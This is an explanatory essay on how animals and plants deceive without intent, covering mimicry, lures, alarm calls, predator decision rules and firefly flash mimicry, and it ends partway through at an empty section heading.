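# Mimicry, Lures and Sexual Deception: How Organisms Deceive without Intent

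## Signals, cues and deception without intention

Biologists call it deception when one organism's appearance, behaviour or scent leads another to respond as if something false were true. They apply the term to insects and plants as well as apes, without implying that the deceiver intends to deceive.

Hoverflies have no sting, but many have the yellow and black bands of wasps, and birds that avoid wasps tend to avoid these flies too. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* answer the courtship flashes of males of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come down to them. An anglerfish has a modified fin spine on its head, often with a fleshy bait at the tip, which it dangles near its mouth until a smaller fish swims within reach. Some orchid flowers look and smell like female bees or wasps. Males try to mate with the flower, pick up pollen and carry it to the next one.

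It is hard to find an intention to mislead in any of these animals, and the orchid has no nervous system with which to form one. Yet the bird, the firefly, the small fish and the bee all make much the same kind of mistake as a person who has been tricked. It is difficult to define that mistake without referring to the deceiver's intentions.

### The traditional definition

Philosophical work on deception mostly starts from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, so a con man whom nobody believes has only tried to deceive. A person can also deceive without speaking, for example by packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief (Kant's example), or by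 wearing a police uniform without being a police officer.

The definition includes the word "intentionally" because a common dictionary definition, causing someone to believe what is false, is far too broad. It would cover a white object that looks red under a red lamp, where nobody has deceived anybody. It would also cover a speaker who mentions a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, which may leave a listener expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis, and another who says in good faith, but wrongly, that there is no talk on Friday. Many philosophers therefore keep "deceive" for the intentional cases and use "mislead" for causing a false belief in any way, intended or not. Chisholm and Feehan (1977) disagreed and allowed that a person can deceive without intending to, but on their broadest definition both speakers count as deceivers.

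None of the four natural cases meets the traditional definition of deception, and the orchid fails most plainly. The hoverfly does nothing to look like a wasp; it just has the bands. The firefly and the anglerfish do act, arguably to get food, but the definition requires an intention to make another animal believe something false. It also requires a victim that can have beliefs. The encyclopedia's examples of such creatures are infants, dogs and "possibly" chimpanzees. It is doubtful whether a male bee has beliefs about flowers, so deleting "intentionally" from the definition might still leave the orchid out.

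Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue against the view that biologists are speaking loosely and that flies do not really deceive. They think a definition should, other things being equal, cover the cases that both science and common sense call deception, since otherwise most researchers in the field would be deeply confused about their own subject. They also point out that observers of monkeys and apes often cannot tell whether an act was intentional, so a definition that requires intention would leave the act unclassified. The first argument is weaker than the second because a science can give an everyday word a technical sense without confusion, as physics did with "work" and researchers on animal signals have done with several of their main terms.

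### Signals and cues

Biologists designed the vocabulary of animal communication to work without reference to intentions, which makes it useful here. *A primer on information and influence in animal communication* (Stegmann, 2013) introduces it with the example of honest fireflies. A flying male, the sender, emits a pulse of light. A female of his species, the receiver, perceives it and responds. When she flashes back, she becomes the sender and he becomes the receiver.

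The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the receiver's response has also evolved. Most later authors quote this definition. A cue is a feature that an organism can learn something from, but that did not evolve to inform it.

Stegmann uses the rattlesnake to show that one sound can contain both a signal and a cue. The rattle probably evolved to warn off other animals, so the rattling is a signal. But the click rate also rises with the snake's body temperature, and the pitch varies with its size. Warm snakes are more agile and therefore more dangerous. When researchers played recorded rattles to California ground squirrels, the squirrels flagged their tails more often after hearing a warm snake's rattle than a cold snake's. The squirrels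 were using the click rate, which is a cue because it did not evolve to convey temperature to them.

Cues can turn into signals. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives the example of a dog, which must bare its teeth before it bites, so other dogs could use the sight of bared teeth to anticipate an attack. Once they responded to that sight, selection could act on the display itself, which became a threat that a dog can make without biting. Smit also distinguishes signals from coercion, in which the sender's behaviour evolved to affect the receiver, but the receiver's response did not evolve to be affected by it. For example, a push moves an animal whether or not its ancestors were ever pushed.

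"Evolved" can include changes through learning as well as genetic change because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, individual learning and social transmission also select among behaviours. For example, a bird may learn to avoid yellow and black insects after being stung, rather than inherit the habit.

Maynard Smith and Harper's conditions do not refer to intention, or even to information. Font and Carazo (2010), in *Animals in translation*, explain why honest communication needs no intention to inform. The sender gains an effect on the receiver's behaviour, while the receiver extracts information for its own use, often against the sender's interests. Senders in general seem unaware of what their signals reveal. If that is right, honest signals can lack intention too. The *Photinus* female who flashes because she is ready to mate, for example, need not intend to tell the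 male anything.

A mimic is an organism that resembles something else, called the model. When a hoverfly resembles a wasp, the hoverfly is the mimic and the wasp is the model. In the orchid's case, the mimic is a plant and the model is a female insect.

Researchers disagree about whether a mimic's resemblance is itself a signal. The hoverfly's bands change how birds behave, and presumably evolved because of that effect, but the birds' response evolved or was learned because of wasps. Artiga and Paternotte conclude that many mimics send no signal, since the receiver has no response that evolved for them. Laidre and Johnstone, in *Animal signals*, instead require that the response benefit both parties on average. A *Photinus* male that is eaten has not benefited, but responding may still be beneficial on average across all the answering flashes he could meet, including those from females of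 his own species. Biologists can study the hoverfly's effect on birds without settling the question, and "sender" and "receiver" remain convenient names for the two parties either way.

### What a trait is for

Several of these definitions depend on the idea that a trait evolved *because of* one of its effects. The heart is philosophers' standard example. It pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, which can be useful too, for instance to a doctor with a stethoscope. But animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they thumped. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, the effect that explains why selection kept traits of that kind. Philosophers also call this the etiological function, from the Greek word for cause.

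The idea goes back to the philosopher Larry Wright. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. The definition doesn't require an effect to precede its cause, because a trait exists now as a result of what it did in earlier generations. Animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and reproduced, and their descendants inherited hearts. The definition also excludes lucky uses. Holding up spectacles is not a function of noses, because it isn't why people have them.

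A screwdriver, by contrast, gets its function from the intention of whoever made it to turn screws. That intention explains why the tool exists, even if it is never used. Artiga and Paternotte use the two examples to argue that a function always depends on a reason for a thing's existence, which comes from a designer in one case and natural selection in the other.

The philosopher Robert Cummins rejects the historical view. He holds that a part's function is whatever it contributes to the capacities of the larger system, regardless of how the part came to be there. On his account, a heart too damaged to pump blood does not have the function of pumping it. The historical account says the damaged heart still has that function but fails to perform it, which is closer to how doctors and biologists usually talk.

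The historical account distinguishes the function of a hoverfly's dark bands from their side effects. The bands might also help the fly warm up in the sun. If selection kept them only for warmth, their effect on birds is a side effect, like the sound of a heartbeat. If selection kept them because birds mistook banded flies for wasps, then misleading birds is part of their function, even when a particular bird is not fooled and eats the fly. The drawback of this account is that every claim about selected function is a claim about the past, for which biologists usually have only indirect evidence.

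### Deception and error

Organisms often misinform each other by accident, and a definition of deception that doesn't require intention must exclude these accidents some other way. Artiga and Paternotte describe a dilemma for accounts modelled on human deception, in which requiring intention excludes the fireflies but dropping the requirement leaves no way to distinguish deception from a mistake.

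Tufted capuchin monkeys in Iguazú National Park, Argentina, provide examples of both. They give "hiccup" calls when they meet cats or snakes on the ground, and listeners look around or run higher into the trees. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) describes experiments in which researchers hang small wooden platforms from branches and put pieces of banana on them. Dominant monkeys take over the platforms. Lower-ranking monkeys nearby then sometimes give hiccups with no predator in sight and no other sign of alarm. The listeners often flee, and the caller gets at the food. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt call these alarms functionally deceptive, and they add that the term doesn't imply that the caller intends to deceive.

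The researchers also recorded a hiccup call that one monkey gave when something moved in the dense undergrowth. The animal was a peccary, a pig-like mammal unlikely to prey on the monkeys. The caller had approached the disturbance and watched the ground, as monkeys did when the researchers set out a model ocelot, so the researchers inferred that it had made a mistake and grouped the call with the genuine predator alarms. The caller misinformed its companions but did not deceive them, even though a monkey that fled on hearing the call would have been as mistaken as one that fled a false alarm at a banana platform.

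Neither their sound nor listeners' reactions distinguish deceptive alarm calls from genuine ones. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt compared capuchins' deceptive "hiccup" calls with their predator alarms and found at best minimal acoustic differences. When they played both kinds to monkeys that were not competing for food, the monkeys reacted as if to a predator equally often. Wild capuchins ignore more alarms when competing for food, apparently because of the context, since the same recordings readily drew reactions elsewhere. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, found evidence of deceptive alarms in a second species, but its members responded to alarm calls more when competition for food was high.

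The peccary call and the banana call must differ in something other than the sound or the listener's false alarm. One candidate is selection, meaning that the trait or behaviour exists at least in part because it misled receivers in the past. Artiga and Paternotte use this criterion to argue that the mistaken monkey does not deceive, because its species has alarm calls only as a result of such calls often enough being about real predators. Another candidate is benefit to the sender, which biologists measure as survival or reproduction. The banana thief benefits by getting food. Both candidates presuppose receiver error, meaning that the receiver treats one state of the world as another.

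| Sender | Model | Receiver | Receiver error | Sender benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoverfly | Wasp | Bird | Treats a harmless fly as a wasp | Escapes being eaten |
| *Photuris* female | *Photinus* female | *Photinus* male | Treats a predator as a mate | A meal |
| Anglerfish | Small prey animal | Smaller fish | Treats a lure as food | A meal |
| Orchid | Female bee or wasp | Male bee or wasp | Treats a flower as a mate | Pollen reaches another flower |

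Selection, receiver error and sender benefit occur together in all four cases, but they don't always do so. A wasp's bands evolved because of their effect on birds, and they benefit the wasp, but a bird that avoids the wasp makes no error. A hoverfly that a bird recognises and eats also has bands shaped by selection, but the bird makes no error and the hoverfly gets no benefit. The peccary call was false, but not because such calls had misled receivers in the past, and the caller might have benefited from its honest mistake if a dominant monkey had dropped a piece of fruit as it fled.

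## Batesian mimicry and the predator's decision

When the naturalists Henry Walter Bates and Alfred Russel Wallace reached the Amazon in 1848, they found butterflies of very different lineages with almost the same colour patterns. Some were inedible and others were good food, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Mimicry*. Bates proposed in *Contributions to an insect fauna of the Amazon Valley* that predators confuse the two and leave both alone. He read the paper to the Linnean Society of London in November 1861 and published it in 1862. Biologists now call a harmless species' resemblance to a defended one Batesian mimicry.

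The mimic only has to carry the pattern. The pattern helps it only if the predator has some reason to avoid the model, extends that avoidance to things that look similar, and does better by avoiding them all than by risking an attack on one.

### How predators come to avoid harmless prey

Many predators have to learn which prey to avoid. Chittka and Osorio (2007) describe experiments from 1935 in which Mostler gave bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and their fly mimics to laboratory-reared birds that had never encountered any of them. At first the birds eagerly attacked all the insects. They learned to reject the stinging ones, and after encountering a wasp they also refused flies that resembled it only crudely. The birds' experience with the wasp protected the flies, which the same birds had readily attacked before.

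In what psychologists call generalisation, an animal applies what it learned about one thing to others that resemble it. This can affect even prey that aren't mimics. *Experimental field tests of Batesian mimicry in the swallowtail butterfly Papilio polytes* describes a feeding experiment with captive bulbuls, a kind of songbird. The birds reacted badly immediately after eating a toxic swallowtail butterfly, and afterwards they ate fewer of the edible swallowtails that mimic it. They also ate slightly fewer edible swallowtails of a form that doesn't mimic it, perhaps because they had become wary of black-winged butterflies in general.

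Wagner, Kraker and colleagues (2026), in *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, followed the process in 25 Italian wall lizards. The models were two species of *Crematogaster*, ants that secrete a contact poison when attacked. Both have a reddish head and a blackish rear, but the middle of the body is blackish in one species and reddish in the other. The mimic, *Camponotus lateralis*, often walks along *Crematogaster* trails and has colour forms that match each species.

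In one experiment, each hungry lizard walked past eight bowls sunk into the floor, with three ants in each. The first two bowls held mimics (*Camponotus*), the next four held models (*Crematogaster*), and the last two held mimics again. In a control run, all eight bowls held mimics. Lizards ate 1.8 times as many *Camponotus* as *Crematogaster*, and 1.9 times as many mimics without experience of the models as with it. Inexperienced lizards often seized a *Crematogaster* and spat it out. Later, some could recognise the ants by sight, and a lizard that hesitated sometimes touched the ant with its tongue before deciding whether to eat it.

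A close colour match did little to reduce the number of mimics eaten. Straight after meeting the models, lizards ate about as many badly matched mimics as well matched ones, and they ate fewer of a jet-black *Camponotus* species that looks like neither model. Wagner and colleagues suggest that being near noxious ants protects an edible one. When they tested the lizards again about two months later, the animals took the inaccurate mimic first in 25 of 30 cases, excluding the few lizards that had eaten most of the models, but still ate similar numbers of both mimics. The order could matter more in the wild, because an ant that isn't the first choice has time to run away or drop off the tree.

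### The attack rule

A bird that avoids everything that looks like a wasp misses some edible flies. A simple calculation gives the point at which avoidance stops being worthwhile.

Suppose that a bird meets prey with a certain appearance, and that a share *q* of the prey with that appearance are models. Eating a mimic gains the bird *b*. Attacking a model costs it *c*, in the same units. An attack finds a mimic with probability 1 − *q* and a model with probability *q*, so if leaving the prey alone is worth zero, attacking pays when

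(1 − *q*)*b* > *qc*.

Equivalently, attacking pays when *q* is less than *b*/(*b* + *c*). For illustration, let *b* = 1 and *c* = 4. The threshold is then 1/5, so mimics are protected until they exceed 80% of the lookalikes. At exactly 80%, the bird breaks even, since in ten attacks it gains 8 from eight meals and loses 8 from two stings.

If half the lookalikes are mimics, a bird that refuses them all wrongly refuses half of them. It still does better than a bird that attacks them all, which loses 1.5 per attack on average. So as long as a bird can't tell the flies from the wasps, refusing them all can be its best policy, even though it makes the receiver error with every fly. The more dangerous the model, the more of these errors the bird can make and still do better by refusing. With *c* = 1, the protection ends when mimics reach half of the lookalikes, but with *c* = 99 it lasts until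 they reach 99%.

Lynn (2005) treats a predator's choice as a problem in signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to respond to a stimulus when unsure which kind it is. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, compare the predator to a statistician, who can reduce false alarms only by missing more real effects. A predator that attacks more mimics will also attack more models by mistake. Birds can come close to the best policy without working it out, individually through learning or as a species through selection over generations.

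The rule covers only one decision at a time. McNamara and Trimmer argue in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions* that the answer can change when an animal makes many choices in a row. Suppose the models are merely poor food, so attacking one wastes time but does no harm. If they become more common, the good prey become rarer, and the predator has less to lose by spending time on a doubtful item. It may then become less choosy, whereas the simple rule predicts more caution. The simple rule is more reliable for models that sting or poison.

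### Too many mimics

The rule implies frequency dependence, which means that a trait's success varies with how common it is relative to alternatives or to its model. Each additional mimic lowers *q* for all the prey that share its appearance, so mimics do best when they are rare.

Jane Van Zandt Brower tested this with starlings in 1960. She painted bands on mealworms and made some bitter with quinine, so the bitter models and edible mimics looked identical. When mimics made up 10%, 30% or 60% of the banded prey, the starlings rejected about 80% of the mimics. When mimics made up 90%, the birds rejected only 17% of them.

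The result fits the rule well, including the steady protection as mimics rose from 10% to 60%, because the rule predicts a switch from avoidance to attack rather than a gradual decline in protection. If the starlings followed the rule, the harm from a mouthful of quinine was more than 1.5 times the benefit of an edible mealworm, since they still avoided banded prey at 60% mimics, and less than 9 times the benefit, since they had mostly stopped avoiding it at 90%. That range is wide, and the experiment included no proportions between 60% and 90% that might have narrowed it.

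Brower's mimics were perfect copies, but *Imperfect Batesian mimicry* (Mappes, Alatalo and Lindström, 1997) tested imperfect ones. Great tits searched for artificial prey, and the researchers varied how common the models were and how bad they tasted, using two strengths of bitter chloroquine. Mimics survived better when models were more common. The effect of taste is less certain. Kikuchi and Pfennig list this experiment among those in which worse-tasting models gave mimics better protection, but Pike and Burman, in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimicry* (2023), point out that only the models clearly benefited from tasting worse. The effect on mimics was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

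Mimics can also harm their models. In the lizard experiment, lizards ate 1.4 times as many *Crematogaster* when those ants were close to the mimics. Wagner and colleagues often saw a lizard that had already learned to avoid the models eat a few mimics and then snap up a model or two from the next bowl. The experiment used equal numbers of models and mimics, which makes these attacks on models more likely. On real trails there are only 2.4 *Camponotus lateralis* workers for every 100 *Crematogaster*. At that ratio, the rule favours avoiding anything with the models' colours if the harm from attacking a model is even a fortieth of the benefit from eating a mimic.

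The safety of mimics and models may depend on more than their ratio. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* describes a simulation in which the absolute density of models determined how safe both were, and adding mimics often did the models no harm. Most experiments keep the total number of prey constant, so researchers remove models whenever they add mimics and cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

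This kind of frequency dependence can also arise without predators as the receivers. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, discuss damselflies, in which some females have the colours of males. Mating can take hours and exposes females to predators, so a female may benefit if her colours lead males to leave her alone. Males are both the models and the receivers. If male-coloured females became common relative to males, males would benefit from investigating anything with male colours, and the females' advantage would shrink. That could explain why both kinds of female persist.

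### Coral snakes and their mimics

If a mimic's protection depends on its model, it should disappear where the model does not live. David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig tested this with snakes in a 2001 study in *Nature*. Coral snakes are highly venomous and have rings of red, black and yellow or white. Two harmless kingsnakes resemble them, one in the south-eastern United States and one in Arizona, and both also live in places without coral snakes.

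The team made about 1,200 replica snakes by squeezing plasticine from caulking guns onto wire, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001). Some had kingsnake rings, some had the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and some were plain brown. The team used the striped ones to check whether predators simply avoid bright colours. They set out all three kinds together at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas, about half of which were within the range of coral snakes. Plasticine keeps tooth marks, so when the researchers collected the replicas weeks later, they could see which ones had been bitten and often by what sort of animal. Most of these predators were mammals such as foxes, coyotes and raccoons, with an occasional black bear.

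If predators had ignored the patterns, about a third of the attacks would have been on ringed replicas. Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine, reports that ringed replicas received about 13% of the attacks in the parts of Arizona with coral snakes. Outside the coral snakes' range, they received about 50% in Arizona and 65% in North Carolina. Karin Pfennig identified the attacks without knowing where each replica had been.

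The figures above one third suggest that where there are no coral snakes, conspicuous rings make a snake worse off than if it were brown. Kikuchi and Pfennig cite genetic evidence that ringed kingsnakes persist in those places, despite the extra attacks, because they interbreed with kingsnakes from inside the coral snakes' range. They add that kingsnakes outside that range have much more red on their backs than coral snakes do, so the resemblance is apparently breaking down.

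These predators may not have learned their caution, since a predator bitten by a coral snake may not survive. Karin Pfennig argued that they had probably inherited it, because animals that attacked ringed snakes died and cautious ones left descendants. In that case selection applied the attack rule over many generations, with *c* close to the value of the predator's life. This explanation doesn't easily account for the significant differences in predator behaviour that the team found between sites on an Arizona mountainside. The sites were no more than about three miles apart, a distance a coyote can easily cover in a night. Researchers can't tell from tooth marks whether the animal that made them inherited its habits or learned them locally.

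### What birds can tell apart

Many hoverflies look like rather poor copies of wasps. Birds may be unable to see the difference, in which case a better copy would gain the fly nothing. Researchers who test real insects can't settle this, because they have only the mimics that exist. A bird that can tell every existing hoverfly from a wasp might still be fooled by a slightly better mimic.

Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, made models of the missing intermediates between flies and wasps. They photographed real insects from 36 angles, turned the photographs into three-dimensional images, blended a fly with a wasp so that shape, colour, pattern and size all changed smoothly from one to the other, and printed the results in full colour. Each of the three series ended with the common wasp. One started from a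 fly that doesn't mimic wasps, one from a hoverfly that looks moderately like a wasp, and one from a hoverfly that looks a lot like one. Each included intermediates that were 25%, 50% and 75% wasp. To a human eye, the best intermediate looks considerably more like a wasp than any real hoverfly does.

The birds were wild great tits in a wood in Cambridge, England. The researchers put out arrays of small dishes with an insect printed on each lid. During training there was a mealworm under every non-mimetic fly and nothing under the wasps. It was winter, and the birds had probably not met a wasp for months. On the first day they showed no preference, and 47% of the first dishes they opened had flies on them. After three weeks, 88% did.

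Then the researchers added the intermediates, all with mealworms underneath. The birds opened the least wasp-like dishes first and moved on to the more wasp-like ones as the others ran out. They improved with practice, and after about ten days they were opening the true wasp dishes significantly later than every other kind, even the ones with insects that were 75% wasp. The 75% mimics were better protected than the 50% ones, but none of the mimics was as safe as a wasp.

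This rules out one explanation for inaccurate mimicry in hoverflies, that birds can't tell them from wasps, but it doesn't show that birds routinely make the distinction. These great tits could compare motionless insects side by side, day after day, and a bird that chose wrongly lost a few seconds but wasn't stung. The printed insects were also imperfect copies. When Taylor and colleagues replaced them with dead specimens, the birds could tell printed flies from real ones, though they still applied what they had learned from the prints. The researchers conclude that birds that leave inaccurate mimics alone in the wild may do so more from lack of motivation than lack of ability.

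A further experiment tested the multiple-models hypothesis, which proposes that a hoverfly somewhat similar to two wasp species gets some protection from each, and so does better than a fly that is equally similar to one of them but unlike the other. The researchers trained birds to expect nothing under wasps of two species. They printed some insects halfway between the two species and others that exaggerated each wasp's differences from the other. This gave them pairs of mimics that were equally similar to the nearest wasp, but only one of each pair also resembled the second.

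The prediction failed. Over almost 6,000 presentations, a mimic's protection depended on how closely it resembled the wasp most like it, and being intermediate between two wasps added nothing. The birds were less selective than in the earlier experiment, possibly because all the new insects were so wasp-like that telling them apart brought little benefit. A halfway mimic might still do well if different predators learn about different wasps in different places or seasons, but the experiment could not test this because all the birds had met both wasps.

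Taylor and colleagues also tested which features birds use to tell wasps from flies. They trained newly hatched chicks to expect food under a fly and none under a wasp, then showed them insects in which shape, colour, pattern and size varied separately. The chicks attacked all the insects, but they took a median of 1.28 seconds to attack a wasp and 0.86 seconds to attack a fly. In nature, such a delay could be long enough for an insect to escape. Wasp-like colour slowed the chicks most. There was some evidence that size mattered too, although the largest and smallest insects differed by only 2 millimetres. Shape and pattern had weaker effects, so a hoverfly with a wasp's colours may be protected even if it lacks a wasp's narrow waist.

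Invertebrate predators were easier to deceive. The team gave praying mantises, jumping spiders and crab spiders a bad experience with the printed wasp and then presented the intermediates. Mantises treated a half-wasp model much as they treated the wasp itself. Crab spiders seemed to do the same, though their results were less clear, and jumping spiders did so only when the model was 75% wasp. The samples were small, with eight mantises and nine jumping spiders. The training also differed, because the birds' mistakes had only wasted their time, so part of the difference between birds and invertebrates could come from the consequences of a mistake rather than from eyesight. Still, a hoverfly whose main enemies are mantises would gain little from resembling a wasp more closely.

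### Why inaccurate mimics persist

Gilbert (2005) complained that research had concentrated on good mimics although "most mimicry is of rather poor quality". Kikuchi and Pfennig later reviewed eleven explanations and found the most support for relaxed selection. Under this explanation, a mimic benefits less from each improvement as it gets closer to its model, and beyond some point predators treat mediocre and excellent mimics alike.

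The attack rule shows how this can happen even when a predator can see the difference. The table uses invented numbers for a bird that glimpses 100 wasps and 100 flies. At a glance, some of the insects look very much like wasps and others only slightly.

| Appearance at a glance | Wasps | Flies | Share that are wasps (*q*) | Does attacking pay if *c* = 4? | Does attacking pay if *c* = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
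| Strongly wasp-like | 90 | 30 | 75% | No | No |
| Weakly wasp-like | 10 | 70 | 12.5% | Yes | No |

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the bird should attack only the weakly wasp-like insects. It gets 70 meals and 10 stings, for a total of 30. Attacking everything would give a total of minus 300, and attacking nothing would give zero. Even with the best available policy, the bird makes 40 mistakes, sparing 30 edible flies and attacking 10 wasps. It could make fewer by looking longer, but that takes time, and the insect may fly off.

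If the sting gets worse, so that *c* = 10, the bird should avoid the weakly wasp-like insects too, even though it can still tell them from the strongly wasp-like ones. The 70 inaccurate flies are then as safe as the 30 accurate ones, so selection no longer favours the better copies.

Pike and Burman tested whether a harsher punishment changes which prey people attack. Thirty volunteers looked at blue and yellow pixel patterns on a screen and decided whether to attack each one. In the models every pixel had an even chance of being blue, while the mimics ranged from an even mix to mostly one colour. Attacking a mimic won a point. Attacking a model lost a point and triggered a wristband, which gave some volunteers a mild electric shock and others only a vibration. Volunteers who risked the shock spared even mimics that looked less like the models than those the other volunteers spared, and they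 hesitated longer before attacking anything that closely resembled the models. Earlier experiments with bitter-tasting prey had given mixed results, and Pike and Burman suspect that the taste was too mild a punishment, since birds tolerate bitter food.

The predator's decision also depends on the other quantities in the rule. Large hoverflies are a bigger meal, which raises *b*, and Kikuchi and Pfennig cite evidence that they tend to be better mimics than small ones. A predator with plenty of other food loses less by passing up an insect it is unsure about. Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues (2004), in *The Effect of Alternative Prey*, found that imperfect mimics disappeared from an experimental population when other prey were scarce, but faced weaker selection when other prey were abundant.

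Scarlet kingsnakes show the effect of *q*. Where coral snakes are common, anything that looks roughly like one is quite likely to be one, so a rough copy is enough to deter predators. Coral snakes become rare towards the edge of their range, and only a close match is still risky to attack. Kikuchi and Pfennig report that kingsnakes are more accurate mimics there. Beyond the range, the rings give no protection and the accuracy is lost.

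Some apparent inaccuracies in mimicry matter only to people. Coral snakes and kingsnakes have their coloured rings in a different order, so hikers in the United States learn a rhyme about which colours touch. Predators apparently ignore the order, although they do respond to the proportion of red to black. In a 1993 experiment that Kikuchi and Pfennig describe, pigeons responded in the same way to pictures of wasps and to pictures of hoverflies that were, by objective measurement, a 50% match to a wasp. This is weak evidence that birds see mimics differently from us, because the pictures suited human eyes better than a pigeon's, and later work found that people rank hoverflies much as pigeons do. The great tits in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, which had solid insects and weeks of practice, were far harder to fool.

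A mimic may also have more than one model without being a compromise between them. *Do Mimic Hoverflies Spatially Match Their Bumblebee Models?* (Umeh, Sydenham and Patten, 2026) examines *Volucella bombylans*, a hoverfly with three colour forms that naturalists have traditionally paired with different bumblebees. The study used sightings from across Norway and data on climate and land cover to estimate where each form of the fly and each group of bumblebees is likely to live. If each form depended on its own model, its distribution should follow that model's most closely.

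Umeh and colleagues instead found that the black-and-red and yellow-banded forms both tended to occur where conditions suited bumblebees in general. Both were most strongly associated with the red-tailed group, which is the traditional model for only one of them. The brownish form had no clear association with any bumblebee. The researchers suggest that predators generalise across many bumblebees, so a fly benefits from living among stinging, furry insects of roughly the right colours and needn't track one species. Maps alone can't confirm this explanation, since flies and bees may simply thrive in the same climate, and the study didn't observe birds choosing prey. The explanation is compatible with the failure of the multiple-models prediction, because a fly could gain no extra protection from being intermediate between two models and still have more ways to resemble one where there are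 many.

Inaccuracy may even help mimics and models coexist. In *Predator decision-making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems*, Sun and Ke simulated populations of both with a predator that forages efficiently, and found that intermediate resemblance made the populations more stable and the mimics more numerous. That explains how imperfect mimicry could last once it exists, but not why an individual fly that looked more like a wasp would not leave more offspring than its neighbours.

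A predator can also keep following a policy after the conditions that made it a good one have changed. According to PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It's Venomous*, nobody has seen a coral snake in the Sandhills of North Carolina since 1960, but the scarlet kingsnakes there have come to resemble coral snakes more closely since then. The most likely reason is that predators kept avoiding the best mimics after the coral snakes were gone. Because *q* is now zero there, predators miss a safe meal each time they avoid a kingsnake.

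## Firefly females that imitate other species' mating flashes

Unlike a hoverfly's bands, which are there whether or not a bird is nearby, a predatory *Photuris* female's false signal is a reply to a male's flash. She has to time her reply, because a flash that attracts males of one firefly species may not attract males of another. The deception works only because males of the prey species already approach lights that answer them in a particular way.

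### The courtship code

In most species of *Photinus* fireflies, males flash as they fly after dusk, while females stay low in the vegetation. Lloyd (1966), in *Studies on the Flash Communication System in Photinus Fireflies*, defines a male's flash pattern as the unit of light that he repeats at fairly regular intervals and that prompts a female to flash back. Some species use a single pulse and others use two or more. Lloyd (1969) notes that the pattern is constant and simple. A female that sees her own species' pattern answers after a characteristic delay. The male turns towards her light, approaches and flashes again, and they usually repeat the exchange until he reaches her.

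The delay is much longer than a firefly's reaction time. Light in the eye can trigger the lantern, the light-producing organ, in about a quarter of a second, but a *Photinus pyralis* female waits about two seconds. In *Photinus macdermotti*, the male gives two flashes two seconds apart and repeats the pair every four to six seconds. The female gives one flash about a second after his second flash. The biologist John Buck compares this kind of courtship to a lock and key because the timing of one sex's flashes fits the other's.

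The male's pattern and the female's answer are both signals by Maynard Smith and Harper's definition. In the dark, the male can see when a light comes on, how bright it is and how long it lasts, but not what kind of animal produces it. Anything that flashes at the right moment can take the female's place, including a person with a flashlight.

### Lloyd's observations

Naturalists already knew that *Photuris* females were carnivorous. People who kept different fireflies together overnight often found one *Photuris* female in the morning and pieces of all the others. In 1951 the entomologist Herbert Barber reported that perched *Photuris* females flashed back at courting *Photinus* males, and asked whether they were luring the males in order to eat them. James Lloyd answered the question in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (1965).

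Lloyd was looking for *Photinus* females, which are so hard to find that an hour or two of searching may turn up only one. He walked around imitating the local males' flashes with a pocket flashlight and watched for answers. Females answered from 6 to 12 metres away, although they seldom answer real males more than 3 metres away. Five times, a *Photuris* firefly answered.

| Place and year | *Photinus* species being imitated | Answer from *Photuris* |
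|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 1963 | *P. ignitus* | One flash after 5.5 seconds, at 14°C |
| Illinois, 1963 | *P. pyralis* | A flash after 2.2 seconds, at 21°C |
| Florida, 1964 | A species close to *P. collustrans* | One long flash after about 1 second, from two females |
| Florida, 6 April 1965 | A species close to *P. consanguineus* | One flash about 1 second after the male's second pulse |
| Florida, 15 April 1965 | A species close to *P. consimilis* | Two long flashes, beginning after 5 seconds, at about 22°C |

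The first four answers matched those of the *Photinus* females. In the last case, Lloyd had found no *Photinus* females and did not know how they answered. He had failed to attract the males with several flashlight signals, but when he copied the *Photuris* female's answer, he attracted several, though not all, of the males he tested. The light was therefore enough to attract a male without the female's scent or any other cue from her.

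On 6 April, Lloyd watched one female for half an hour, and she answered twelve passing males. One flew into a stream and two flew into the grass below her, where she probably could not see their flashes. Eight came within a metre before she stopped answering them. She made her flashes much dimmer as males approached. The twelfth landed about 7 centimetres away. A few flashes later, Lloyd turned on a light and found her holding him and chewing the shield behind his head.

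Lloyd did not identify the species of these *Photuris* females because the classification of the genus was too confused. His observations therefore did not show whether each female had one false answer or several. Lloyd settled the question in a 1975 study by switching flashlight patterns in front of the same female. According to Time's *Fireflies Fatales*, she often changed her answer to suit the new pattern, and one female could imitate the females of at least three species. El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt (2009), in *Firefly Femmes Fatales*, give the number as four for *Photuris versicolor*.

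### How often the deception succeeds

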